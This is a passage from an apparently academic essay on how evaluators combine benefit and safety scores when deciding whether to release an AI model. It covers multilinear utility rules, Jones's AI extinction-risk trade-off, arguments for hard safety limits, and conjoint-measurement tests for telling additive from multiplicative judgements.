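If safety is utility independent of benefit, the same is true the other way round:

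u(b, s) = h(b)·u(0, s) + u(b, 0)

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

[f(s) − 1] / u(0, s) = [h(b) − 1] / u(b, 0)

The left side depends only on safety and the right side only on benefit. They can be equal for every combination only if both equal the same constant, k. Substituting back gives

u(b, s) = u(b, 0) + u(0, s) + k·u(b, 0)·u(0, s)

If the scores are in units of utility, u(b, 0) is k_b·b and u(0, s) is k_s·s. Requiring u(1, 1) = 1 then makes the coefficient on b·s equal to 1 − k_b − k_s, which gives the multilinear rule.

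That last step needs care, because a score from a rating scale may not be in units of utility. Keeney (1976) gives the example of fish in a polluted stream. Losing half of them for certain has the same expected loss as an even chance of losing all or none, but he expects most people to prefer the certain loss. Similarly, an evaluator may find an even chance of *b* = 0 or 1 only as good as a certain 0.4. A benefit of 0.4 should then enter the formula as 0.5, and the analyst has to convert the other benefit scores to utilities in the same way before looking for an interaction.

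**Additive independence** is stronger still. Keeney mentions earlier work by Peter Fishburn and Robert Pollak on what preferences among lotteries imply for the form of a utility function, and additive independence is a condition of this kind. It concerns a choice between two lotteries:

- an even chance of the best on both sides (*b* = 1, *s* = 1) or the worst on both (*b* = 0, *s* = 0);
- an even chance of high benefit with low safety (*b* = 1, *s* = 0) or low benefit with high safety (*b* = 0, *s* = 1).

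Each lottery gives a 50% chance of high benefit and a 50% chance of high safety. They differ only in whether the two high scores occur together. The additive formula holds exactly when the evaluator is indifferent between the lotteries in every comparison of this type. In the multilinear formula, the all-or-nothing lottery is worth 0.5 and the mixed lottery is worth (k_b + k_s)/2, so indifference means that k_b + k_s = 1.

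An evaluator who prefers the all-or-nothing lottery regards benefit and safety as complements, so k_b + k_s is below 1 and the interaction is positive. *Preferences and Utility*, a textbook section, illustrates complements with a plane ticket and a hotel room for the same day, each of little use without the other. An evaluator who prefers the mixed lottery regards benefit and safety as substitutes, like two outings on a day when one would be enough, so k_b + k_s is above 1 and the interaction is negative.

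Substitution is possible in a release decision, though it sounds odd. If a model's main benefit is repairing vulnerable software, that benefit may be worth most when attacks are most likely, including attacks that the release itself makes easier. An evaluator who reasons this way would value the same improvement in repair skill more when the hazard is high.

The term "multiplicative" can mislead in this literature. Keeney's theorem for two attributes is often stated as "the utility function is either additive or multiplicative", where "multiplicative" means the multilinear form with any nonzero interaction. The simple product b·s is only the extreme case of that form. Strictly, the theorem as Panchal states it excludes the simple product, because it assumes that the evaluator prefers more benefit even at the worst level of safety.

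### The invented case under the multilinear rule

Suppose an analyst asks an evaluator directly for trade-offs and finds that k_b = 0.10 and k_s = 0.40. The interaction is then 0.50, and the three options from the earlier example score as follows.

| Option | *b* | *s* | 0.10·b | 0.40·s | 0.50·b·s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.175 | 0.415 |
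| Limited release | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.055 | 0.300 | 0.206 | **0.561** |
| Hold | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |

Limited release scores clearly highest, and general release scores only slightly above holding. The product term decides this result. An additive evaluator who weighted benefit and safety in the same one-to-four ratio (0.2 and 0.8) would hold the model back, scoring holding at 0.80, limited release at 0.71 and general release at 0.48.

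For the multilinear evaluator, going from no benefit to full benefit is worth 0.10 when safety is at its worst and 0.60 when safety is at its best. This evaluator cares a lot about benefit, but mostly in models that are reasonably safe.

### What expected utility implies

The independence conditions narrow down the formula but give no reason for an interaction to be large or small, whereas expected utility theory can. Keeney and Raiffa advise assigning a suitable utility to each possible consequence, averaging the utilities weighted by probability, and choosing the action with the highest average. The implications for benefit and hazard depend on whether the harm would destroy the benefit.

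Let u0 be the value of the status quo, g the gain from release and p the chance of a disaster. Suppose first that the harm is separate from the benefit. A model helps programmers and sometimes helps fraudsters too, but the programmers keep their gains when somebody else is defrauded. If the disaster causes a loss L, the expected value of release is

u0 + g − p·L

This is the additive rule of ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

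Now suppose that the disaster destroys everything, including the benefit. If that outcome has a value of zero, the expected value of release is

(1 − p)·(u0 + g) = u0 + g − p·u0 − p·g

The final term, −p·g, is an interaction, because a gain is worth less when there is a larger chance that nobody will be left to enjoy it. Release is better than the status quo only if

p < g / (u0 + g)

With u0 = 10 and g = 2, the cutoff is 2/12, or 16.7%. At that risk, the main hazard term, p·u0, is 1.67 and the interaction, p·g, is only 0.33. An evaluator who left out the interaction would set the cutoff at g/u0, or 20%. If the gain were 0.1 instead of 2, the cutoff would be 0.99% with the interaction and 1% without it. A single model presumably adds little compared with everything people already value, so the judgments of evaluators who reason this way should look almost additive.

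An intermediate case may be the most common in practice. A serious attack carried out with a model could lead the developer to withdraw it, which would end the benefit but leave the rest of the world intact. The expected value is then u0 + g − p·(L + g). The interaction is again −p·g, but it now has to be compared with p·L, and the harm from one attack, L, may be no larger than the model's benefit, g. An evaluator could therefore show a strong interaction without considering extinction.

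This arithmetic gives a rough check on any estimated weights. Suppose the safest option carries no risk of total disaster, the most hazardous one carries a risk P, and the most beneficial one brings a gain G. If *b* and *s* rise in proportion to the gain and the probability of survival, then under expected utility the interaction divided by k_s equals G/u0, and the interaction divided by k_b equals P/(1 − P). In the invented case these ratios are 1.25 and 5, so the evaluator would have to believe that the most beneficial option more than doubles the value of everything and that the most hazardous one has an 83% chance of causing total disaster. An evaluator with an interaction that large is probably considering something else, such as withdrawal after an accident, or using a rule that does not come from expected utility.

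### Jones's model of AI and existential risk

The best-known application of the all-or-nothing case is *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when a society should use AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. A version appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

In Jones's simpler model, society chooses how long to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed risk of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years of consumption.

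At a yearly risk of 2%, growth divided by risk is 5. That is below 6, so society should never start. At 1% the ratio is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years of consumption. How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures to illustrate the trade-off.

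His richer model is closer to a release decision, because adopting the AI carries a single, immediate risk. Society should adopt it if the expected utility with AI, after allowing for the chance of extinction, exceeds the utility without it. The highest acceptable risk is

1 − U(no AI) / U(AI)

This equals g/(u0 + g), where u0 is the utility of a future without AI and g is the utility that AI adds. Jones assumes 2% growth and a 1% yearly death rate without AI, and calculates the cutoff for several kinds of benefit.

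| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

All twelve cutoffs come from one combination rule. They range from about 2% to 95% because the rule depends on how good the benefit is, and people can disagree enormously about that. When γ is 2 or 3, there is a ceiling on the utility that consumption can bring, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Jones points out that a lower death rate, by contrast, is "in the same units" as existential risk, so the falling value of consumption does not apply to it.

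The table also gives the size of the interaction. At a cutoff of 4.9%, the gain is worth about 5% of the status quo, so the interaction term, −p·g, is about 5% of the main hazard term. At a cutoff of 29%, the gain is worth about 41% of the status quo, so treating the rule as additive would be a serious mistake.

Giving more weight to the future can move the cutoff in either direction. For immediate infinite consumption with γ = 2, Jones finds that less discounting lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not affect the death rate, because more is at stake in an extinction. If AI halves the death rate, less discounting raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%, because many future people would gain from longer lives. Two evaluators who both say they care about the long term could therefore reach opposite decisions about a release if they disagree about how AI will affect the death rate.

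Disagreement could also depend on income. In the simpler model, poorer people gain more utility from extra consumption and would accept larger risks to get it. Safety reviewers and executives at frontier developers are mostly well paid, so the risk they would accept for a given benefit may not be typical of the people a release affects.

None of these percentages should be taken as a limit for a frontier model, because Jones's planner decides whether humanity should use a growth-accelerating AI at all, while a developer decides whether to add one model to a world that already has others. The developer's decision therefore depends on how much gain and risk the new model adds. Jones acknowledges that his economic model also leaves out the option of waiting until safety research has reduced the risk. His 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a later paper on how much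 to spend on reducing it. His economic model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and that their view could justify stricter cutoffs.

### Where zero benefit is

A more basic problem with the simple product is that it scores holding a model back as 0, the same as a release at the worst level of safety, however catastrophic that level is. An evaluator who used this rule would prefer a release with *b* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.01 to holding the model back, because 0.0001 is more than zero. Developers do sometimes hold models back, so either they don't use the simple product or they don't assign holding back a benefit of zero.

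Expected utility suggests that the benefit scale should start from disaster. Multiplication makes sense in (1 − p)·(u0 + g) because the second factor is measured from that point and includes the status quo, u0. Holding keeps the status quo, which is worth a great deal. Suppose that u0 is 10, that general release adds 2, and that limited release adds 55% of that. Measured from disaster and scaled so that general release scores 1, the benefit scores are 1 for general release, 0.925 for limited release and 0.833 for holding. With the same safety scores as before, the products are 0.35, 0.69 and 0.83. Holding moves from last place to first solely because the benefit scale starts at a different point.

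The multilinear rule can be rewritten to show the same thing. With k_b = 0.10 and k_s = 0.40, it ranks options exactly as the product

(b + 0.8)·(s + 0.2)

does. So it is a simple product whose zeros lie below the bottom of the two scales, by 0.8 for benefit and 0.2 for safety. Estimating k_b and k_s amounts to letting evaluators' answers decide where the zeros are, which seems safer than assuming that they coincide with the worst options on the list.

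Health economists, who have faced this problem for decades, measure treatments in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the length of life by a score for its quality. Multiplying makes sense here because quality makes no difference when the length of life is zero. *The Zero-Condition* (Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues, 1998) shows that when a condition of this kind holds, a simple test on lotteries is enough to justify the product form. This condition seems to have no equivalent for releases, since a developer who expects no benefit from an option still cares whether it is dangerous.

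Where to set zero is disputed even in health. The usual convention gives death a score of 0, so any condition that people consider worse than death must have a negative score. *Drop Dead* (2020), published by the Office of Health Economics, reports that there is no agreed lower bound for such scores and argues that the convention is unnecessary. Negative scores would be awkward for releases too. If a new model is slightly worse for users than the one it replaces, an analyst who sets zero at the old model might give it *b* = −0.2. Under the simple product, improving its safety from 0.5 to 1 would then lower its value from −0.1 to −0.2.

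In *Add or Multiply?*, Tofallis (2014) recommends multiplying attributes because additive rankings can change markedly with the method used to put attributes on a common scale, and multiplying makes this step unnecessary. This works for quantities with a natural zero, such as weight or price. Switching from kilograms to pounds, for example, multiplies every product by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. This advantage does not extend to *b* and *s*, because their zero is the worst option under consideration, which is not a natural zero.

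Suppose the analyst adds a far more dangerous option to the invented case, and the existing safety scores move into the upper half of the scale. General release goes from 0.35 to 0.675 and limited release from 0.75 to 0.875. The products are now 0.675 and 0.481, so general release overtakes limited release although neither has changed. An additive ranking survives the same change if the analyst doubles the weight on safety relative to benefit, because each step on the new scale covers twice as much hazard. (An analyst who forgets to do this runs into the trouble Tofallis describes.)

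In the working-paper version, *Add or multiply?* (2014), Tofallis also points out that multiplying allows for diminishing returns, which simple weighted sums do not. But adding a curved function of benefit, such as its square root, to the safety term gives diminishing returns without any interaction between benefit and safety. Evidence that evaluators care less about each further gain in benefit is therefore not evidence that they multiply.

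### For and against hard limits

Some people multiply scores because they do not want strength on one side to make up for failure on the other. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) scores institutions by the geometric mean of six capabilities, so a zero on any of them, such as human oversight, makes the total zero. This protection works only at or very near zero. If five capabilities score 1 and oversight scores 0.01, the geometric mean is still 0.46. Ruling out nearly absent oversight requires a minimum oversight score.

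Part of Sarker's framework combines expected harm and several kinds of benefit in a weighted sum, but only for decisions that respect law, rights and safety. A decision that breaks one of these constraints is "not a low-utility solution; it is infeasible". Sarker, an independent researcher, proposed the framework and tested it only on synthetic data, so it illustrates the structure without showing that it works.

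The moral case for a hard limit starts from who gets the benefits and who bears the harm. If a company's customers gain from a model and strangers die in an attack carried out with it, the customers' gains don't compensate the strangers, who never agreed to the risk. A weighted sum treats the two groups as one person making a trade-off. On this view, some risks are wrong to impose without consent, however useful the product is. The argument is weaker when the same people bear the risk and receive the benefit, or when the benefit consists of lives saved.

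A hard limit also has practical advantages. A developer knows more about its model's benefits than anyone else and has a financial interest in releasing it, so a rule that lets benefits offset hazards encourages optimistic forecasts of the benefits. A hard limit removes that incentive, although the developer still has a reason to underestimate the hazard. Outsiders can also check compliance without agreeing on what a scientific discovery or an hour of saved work is worth. And a limit fixed in advance may be easier to keep when a valuable model is ready and a competitor is about to release one, though Anthropic's retreat from its unconditional commitment suggests that competition can weaken limits too.

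Expected utility alone can produce something very like a hard limit. If the benefits have a ceiling, some level of hazard is too high for any of them to justify. In Jones's model, with γ = 2 and no change in the death rate, even infinite consumption doesn't justify a risk above 7.1%. In the invented case, an option with the maximum benefit beats holding only if its safety score is above one third. An evaluator who always refuses options below that score may still be weighing benefits against hazards. But this kind of limit has to move if the range of possible benefits changes, as it does in Jones's model when AI also extends life.

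The main objection to a hard limit is that tiny differences in the score can decide the outcome. With a limit of *s* = 0.9, a model that would cure a major disease fails at 0.899, while a trivial chatbot passes at 0.901. Nobody can measure hazard that precisely, so the decision may depend on an error in the estimate. A hard limit also gives developers a strong reason to argue about the last hundredth of the score. A rule that penalises hazard more and more steeply avoids the jump, but loses much of the simplicity that made the limit attractive.

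Limits on individual releases also fail to control the total risk. If ten models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, they all pass a 2% limit, but the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 9.6%. A limit on the combined risk would fix this, but the company would then have to decide which models get a share of the allowed risk, and the obvious way is to compare their benefits.

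Finally, a hard limit can rule out every option. Holding a model back is not always safe, for instance if attackers already have a similar model and defenders need this one to keep up. If releasing and holding back both exceed the limit, the rule can't decide between them, and the evaluator has to compare how bad they are. Advocates of hard limits therefore have to explain what to do in such cases, and researchers who want to describe an advocate's rule have to include these cases in their study.

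## Which judgements can tell the rules apart

Many judgements record only which options an evaluator prefers or approves. They may not show whether the evaluator adds benefits and hazards or multiplies them, because both rules can produce the same preferences. Collecting more judgements of this kind won't necessarily help, even if every candidate rule is stated exactly. To tell the rules apart, a study needs judgements of how much better one option is than another, or cases in which multiplication has effects that addition cannot reproduce.

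### Rankings

Suppose two evaluators rate nine hypothetical releases from 0 to 100 without error. The releases form a factorial design, which pairs each level of benefit (low, medium or high) with each level of safety (also low, medium or high). The first evaluator scores low as 0.1, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.9, then averages the benefit and safety scores and multiplies by 100.

| Adding | Low safety | Medium safety | High safety |
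|---|---|---|---|
| Low benefit | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Medium benefit | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| High benefit | 50 | 70 | 90 |

The second evaluator scores the levels at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and multiplies benefit by safety before multiplying by 100.

| Multiplying | Low safety | Medium safety | High safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low benefit | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Medium benefit | 12 | 36 | 60 |
| High benefit | 20 | 60 | 100 |

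The corner contrast measures the interaction in a table like this. It is the high-high rating, minus the two mixed ratings, plus the low-low rating. In the first table it is 90 − 50 − 50 + 10 = 0, because raising benefit from low to high adds 40 points at either level of safety. In the second it is 100 − 20 − 20 + 4 = 64, because raising benefit adds 16 points when safety is low and 80 when it is high.

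But taking logs turns a product into a sum and leaves the ranking unchanged. To base 10, the second table becomes:

| Logs of the second table | Low safety | Medium safety | High safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low benefit | 0.60 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| Medium benefit | 1.08 | 1.56 | 1.78 |
| High benefit | 1.30 | 1.78 | 2.00 |

Going from low to medium benefit now adds 0.48 in every column, and going from medium to high adds 0.22, so the corner contrast is 0. An additive evaluator with these scores would rank the nine releases in the same order as the multiplying evaluator.

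The rankings in the two original tables differ in one respect. The first evaluator ties the medium-medium release with the mixed corners, at 50 each, while the second puts it above them, at 36 against 20. This difference shows only that the levels are spaced differently, not that the second evaluator multiplies. An additive evaluator who scored the levels at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would also put the medium-medium release above the mixed corners, at 60 against 50.

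Taking logs of all ratings as a precaution doesn't help. The corner contrast of the first table becomes −0.44, so the analyst would report an interaction for someone who only adds.

Rankings don't identify the multilinear rule either. With k_b = 0.10 and k_s = 0.40, the rule orders options by (b + 0.8)·(s + 0.2). Taking the logarithm gives a sum, log(b + 0.8) + log(s + 0.2), that orders them identically. Every multilinear rule under which more benefit and more safety are always improvements can be rewritten as a sum in a similar way without changing the ranking.

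### Yes-or-no decisions

Approvals contain less information than a full ranking. Anthropic's wording about benefits exceeding costs fits both a ratio and a difference, and a stricter standard has the same ambiguity. If harm is above zero, a reviewer who requires benefit divided by harm to be at least *c* approves the same releases as one who requires benefit minus *c* times harm to be at least zero. Here is an invented example with *c* = 4:

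| Release | Benefit | Harm | Benefit ÷ harm | Benefit − 4 × harm | Both reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 | approve |
| B | 30 | 6 | 5 | 6 | approve |
| C | 8 | 3 | 2.7 | −4 | refuse |

Reviewers who use different rules will disagree about which release should go first, because A has the better ratio of benefit to harm and B has the better difference. The researcher can tell from their answers which rule each reviewer uses, but only if the amounts of benefit and harm are already known in units with a real zero, such as dollars or lives. If the researcher has to infer the amounts from the answers, the rules again can't be told apart, because ranking releases by the ratio of benefit to harm gives the same order as ranking them by the difference between the logarithms of benefit and harm.

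Yes-or-no decisions are better at revealing hard limits. With enough of them, a researcher can find the lowest safety score a reviewer accepts at each level of benefit. For example, an additive reviewer might put 20% of the weight on benefit and approve anything with an overall value of at least 0.7. The lowest acceptable safety score then falls steadily from 0.875 at *b* = 0 to 0.625 at *b* = 1. If the reviewer also has a hard limit at *s* = 0.7, the lowest acceptable score stops falling once benefit reaches 0.7, and no rescaling of benefit or safety removes that flat stretch.

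The flat stretch could also mean that the reviewer sees no further value in benefits above 0.7. To check, the researcher can ask whether the reviewer would still prefer *b* = 0.9 to *b* = 0.7 in a very safe model. A reviewer who says yes, but will not accept any extra hazard for the larger benefit, probably has a limit on hazard.

### What the order of preferences can establish

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published conjoint measurement, a theory of what a researcher can learn from rankings alone. It applies when people rank combinations of two attributes and there is no separate measure of either. Tversky (1967) described the problem as finding the scales and the combination rule at the same time.

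The theory's basic condition, **independence**, requires that an evaluator who prefers one level of benefit to another do so at every level of safety, and that preferences between levels of safety likewise hold at every level of benefit. Preferential independence reduces to this condition when there are two attributes.

**Double cancellation** is a stronger condition. Suppose an evaluator has two preferences:

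- medium benefit with low safety over low benefit with medium safety;
- high benefit with medium safety over medium benefit with high safety.

An additive evaluator must then prefer high benefit with low safety to low benefit with high safety. To see why, let f be the value of a benefit level and g the value of a safety level, with L, M and H for low, medium and high. The two preferences are

f(M) + g(L) > f(L) + g(M)

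f(H) + g(M) > f(M) + g(H)

Adding them puts f(M) and g(M) on both sides. Cancelling these terms leaves

f(H) + g(L) > f(L) + g(H)

A ranking can satisfy independence and still fail this test. In the invented example below, 9 is the best release and 1 the worst.

| Rank | Low safety | Medium safety | High safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low benefit | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Medium benefit | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| High benefit | 4 | 8 | 9 |

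More benefit and more safety always improve the rank. The evaluator has both required preferences (3 over 2, and 8 over 7) but prefers low benefit with high safety to high benefit with low safety (6 over 4). No additive rule can produce this ranking, whatever scores the researcher gives the levels. Multiplying positive scores can't produce it either, because taking logs turns the product into a sum.

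Double cancellation therefore tests whether an evaluator's rule belongs to the family that includes both adding and multiplying, but it cannot distinguish between rules within that family. If a study reports that its rankings "satisfy additive conjoint measurement", the evaluators may still have multiplied rather than added.

A small design also makes the test easy to pass. *Investigation of an Error Theory for Conjoint Measurement Methodology* (Nygren, 1983) gives a formula that counts one test for each choice of three levels from each factor, so a 2×2 design has no tests, a 3×3 design has one, and a 5×5 design has 100.

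### Tests with a third attribute

In 1971 David Krantz and Amos Tversky extended these tests to three attributes. They considered four simple rules: additive (A + B + C), multiplicative (A × B × C), distributive (A × (B + C)) and dual-distributive (A + B × C). In a release decision, the third attribute could be the number of people who get access. An evaluator who adds benefit and safety for each user and then multiplies the sum by the number of users follows the distributive rule.

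An evaluator's ranking of releases can be enough to reveal this rule. Suppose release X reaches two million users with a benefit of 1 per user, and release Y reaches one million with a benefit of 3 per user. If safety adds nothing per user, the evaluator prefers Y, by 3 to 2. If safety adds 5 per user in both releases, the evaluator prefers X, by 12 to 8. An evaluator who only adds, or who only multiplies positive scores, could never reverse their preference in this way, because their trade-off between access and benefit doesn't depend on safety. That property is preferential independence, which Krantz and Tversky call joint independence.

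They also proposed two more complicated cancellation tests to separate the distributive and dual-distributive rules. Nygren points out that the dual-distributive test is very hard to use because it needs five levels of each attribute (125 combinations) and five particular preferences before it can begin.

The tests have a poor record on simulated data. Nygren describes a 1979 study in which Emery and Barron generated 92 data sets from known rules and used the tests to try to identify each rule. The tests correctly classified all 20 additive sets. Of the 36 distributive sets, they correctly identified 23 and classified 6 as additive; for the other 7, several distributive rules remained possible. They identified none of the 36 dual-distributive sets and classified 21 of them as additive. In total, 27 of the 72 non-additive sets were misclassified as additive, because a ranking can satisfy the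 additive conditions by chance when the design is small.

Real evaluators also make mistakes, and in 1983 there was little theory of how many violations should count against a rule. Statisticians have since developed probabilistic versions of the tests. *Conjoint Analysis* compared the diagnoses from the tests with those from *goodness of fit*, which measures how closely a rule's predictions match the data, and found a number of conflicts for additive and distributive rules. Researchers planning a release study that uses rankings should therefore simulate each candidate rule under the study's design before recruiting anyone, to see how often the analysis picks the right one.

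### Zeros and changes of sign

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum only if the scores are positive. If the safety score is 0, the product is 0 at every level of benefit, so an evaluator who multiplies is indifferent between a useless model and a very beneficial one. An evaluator who adds still prefers the more beneficial model, and no rescaling can turn the first evaluator's ties into preferences.

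A hard limit also produces ties if the evaluator treats all rejected options as equally unacceptable. These ties occur at every safety level below the limit, whereas a product produces ties only when safety is exactly zero. The researcher therefore needs at least two low levels of safety to distinguish the two rules.

The evaluator's zero, the safety level at which extra benefit stops counting, is hard to find because it may lie well below the safety of the most hazardous option in the study. An evaluator who ranks options by (b + 0.8)·(s + 0.2) still prefers more benefit at *s* = 0, even though benefit and safety interact strongly in that rule. So ties are good evidence against adding, but their absence doesn't rule out an interaction.

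If an evaluator multiplies the number of users by the net good per user, changing the sign of the net good reverses their preference between a larger and a smaller release. If each user gains 2 units on balance, a release to ten people is worth 20 and a release to one person is worth 2. If each user loses 2 units, the values are −20 and −2, so the evaluator prefers the smaller release. No rule that adds separate values for access and net good allows this reversal.

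This is probably the easiest form of multiplication to detect in release decisions, but the quantities multiplied are access and net good, not benefit and safety. The same evaluator could calculate net good by subtracting harm from benefit, so a study that finds the reversal should not report that its evaluators multiply benefit by safety.

### Ratings, and whether their intervals mean anything

A corner contrast of 64 is evidence of multiplication only if equal steps on the rating scale represent equal steps in value, and evaluators may not use the scale that way. Suppose the additive evaluator is reluctant to give very high marks and rates the best release 80 instead of 90. The contrast is then −10 instead of 0, and an analyst could mistake that reluctance for an interaction.

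Psychologists who ask people for numerical judgements have met a more serious version of this problem. Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, reanalysed nine experiments on qualities such as the heaviness of weights, the loudness of tones and the likeableness of personality traits. People judged pairs of items, sometimes by their "ratio" and sometimes by their "difference". Actual ratios and differences can rank the same pairs of numbers differently. For example, 4/1 is larger than 7/3, but 4 − 1 is smaller than 7 − 3. Yet the judgements came in nearly the same order under both instructions, so people were apparently doing the same thing each time.

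The examples in the instructions help explain why the answers can still look like ratios. Researchers commonly illustrated the scale with "one eighth", "one quarter", "one half", "equal", "twice", "four times" and "eight times". If people judge differences and move up one example for each equal increase in the difference, their numbers grow exponentially and fit a ratio model. In one experiment, people judged "ratios" of the easterliness of American cities. Easterliness has no natural zero, so these ratios have no meaning, but Birnbaum reports that a ratio model fitted the judgements well.

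Even if people do the same thing for both instructions, the order of their judgements alone cannot show whether they divide or subtract. Warren Torgerson argued in 1961 that choosing between the two descriptions was "a decision, not a discovery". Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978), in *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison*, tried to tell the two apart by asking for comparisons between pairs. They had 23 students complete six tasks judging how likeable people with various traits were. One task asked for the ratio of two differences, such as how many times larger the gap between "sincere" and "mean" is than the gap between another two traits. Such ratios are meaningful because a difference has a natural zero, where the two traits are equally likeable.

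The students' answers to this task followed a ratio of differences. The plotted curves crossed where the first two traits were equally likeable, and no rescaling can remove such a crossing. A subtraction model with one set of trait scores also accounted for the answers to all six tasks. Scores from a ratio model predicted the "ratio" judgements well but did not fit other tasks. They implied that "sincere" and "excited" were further apart (1.22) than "thrifty" and "mean" (1.04), but most students judged the opposite.

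Hagerty and Birnbaum concede that a modified ratio theory can reproduce all the orders equally well, but they reject it because it needs two sets of scores for the same traits. Their conclusion therefore depends on scale convergence, the assumption that a trait keeps the same score from task to task. *Malleability of "Ratio" Judgments of Occupational Prestige* likewise argues that researchers need extra constraints of this kind to tell whether people are dividing or subtracting.

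Even the physical procedure can affect the answers. In *Judgments of differences and ratios of subjective heaviness* (Masin and Brancaccio, 2017), people's judgements were linear in the differences in heaviness when they lifted weights with one hand, but nonlinear when they used both.

These results do not show that safety reviewers subtract harm from benefit, because the participants compared items on a single quality and their answers had no consequences. The point about response scales still applies to reviewers, since it is mostly arithmetic. If reviewers are asked how many times better one release is than another, and their answers fit a multiplicative rule, the wording of the question may have produced the fit.

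A researcher can instead ask reviewers how many times as large the improvement from low to high benefit is in a safe model as in a hazardous one. The evaluator in the first table would answer 1, since both improvements are worth 40 points. The evaluator in the second would answer 5, since the improvements are worth 80 and 16 points. If these answers agree with the corner contrasts in the same people's ratings, an analyst has much better reason to trust the intervals between ratings. The analyst would still have to separate an interaction from random error when fitting the data.

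### Choices between gambles

Choices between gambles don't require a rating scale, because the probabilities provide the numbers. In the test of additive independence, an evaluator chooses between an even chance of the best or worst release and an even chance of the two mixed corners (high benefit with high hazard, or low benefit with low hazard). If the ratings are utilities, both gambles are worth 50 to the adding evaluator, while the first is worth 52 and the second 20 to the multiplying evaluator. The gap of 32 is half the corner contrast, so this choice tests directly for the interaction.

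Taking logarithms of the utilities can now change preferences between gambles. An evaluator whose utilities were the logs of those in the second table would rank all nine sure releases as the multiplying evaluator does, but would be indifferent between the gambles.

The drawback is that choices between gambles also depend on attitudes to risk. Suppose someone rates releases as in the first table but is cautious, so that their utility is the square root of the rating. They choose the mixed gamble, because its average utility is 7.1, compared with 6.3 for the gamble on the best or worst release. Their choices between gambles therefore show a negative interaction even though their ratings show none. Neither answer is wrong, because the ratings describe how good they think each release would be, while the gambles also reflect how much they dislike ending up with the worst. Since the outcome of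 a real release is uncertain, the gambles seem closer to the decision, provided evaluators can think clearly about artificial odds of a catastrophe.

Repeated choices between options with certain outcomes are closer to rankings than to measurements of how much people prefer one option to another. Choice models can estimate the size of those preferences from how consistently people choose, but only by assuming a particular pattern of random error.

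| What the study collects | What it can distinguish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no decision | Very little | Adding, multiplying or a hard limit |
| Many yes-or-no decisions | A hard limit from a gradual trade-off | Ratio or difference |
| Rankings with positive scores | The family of adding and multiplying from rules that break independence or double cancellation | Adding, multiplying or multilinear |
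| Rankings by known amounts of benefit and harm | Ratio from difference | Whether evaluators value those amounts in proportion |
| Rankings that include a true zero | Simple product from adding; with several low safety levels, product from hard limit | Multilinear rules whose zeros lie below the listed options |
| Rankings with a third attribute | Distributive rules from purely additive or multiplicative ones | Adding or multiplying throughout, if scores are positive |
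| Ratings with untested intervals | The same as rankings | Whether an interaction comes from the evaluator's values or the response scale |
| Ratings with trustworthy intervals, or comparisons of improvements | Adding, simple product and multilinear, including the size of the interaction | How evaluators treat uncertain outcomes |
| Choices between gambles | Adding from rules with an interaction in utility | Whether the interaction comes from benefit and safety themselves or from attitudes to risk |
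| Repeated choices between sure options | The same as rankings; more if the assumed error pattern is right | Whether that assumption is right |

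## Asking evaluators directly for trade-offs

An analyst can interview evaluators one at a time, asking each to choose between gambles and to compare improvements. The answers can show whether the evaluator combines attributes by adding or by multiplying. The analyst and evaluator first agree on the options and attributes, then fix the worst and best level of each attribute, test for independence, and finally assess the weights. A few answers are enough to calculate k_b and k_s, the two constants of the multilinear rule.

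Keeney's *A Utility Function for Examining Policy Affecting Salmon in the Skeena River* (1976) gives a worked example from British Columbia. Keeney interviewed Ray Hilborn, who was modelling the river's salmon, and Hilborn answered as he expected the fishermen to answer. Keeney calls the results preliminary and says the groups themselves should be interviewed before any serious evaluation of policy. Answers that a safety researcher gives on behalf of executives are preliminary too, and the executives themselves should be interviewed before any serious evaluation.

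### Options, attributes and levels

Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, advises analysts to compare options of the same kind and to include a baseline of doing nothing, which for a release means holding the model back. He also wants people to be able to judge one option without knowing whether another will go ahead. In his example, he can't say what coffee is worth to him until he knows whether he will get milk. Similarly, a cyber-defence version of a model for vetted users may be worth much less if the public can use the general version. The analyst should then treat the two versions as one option.

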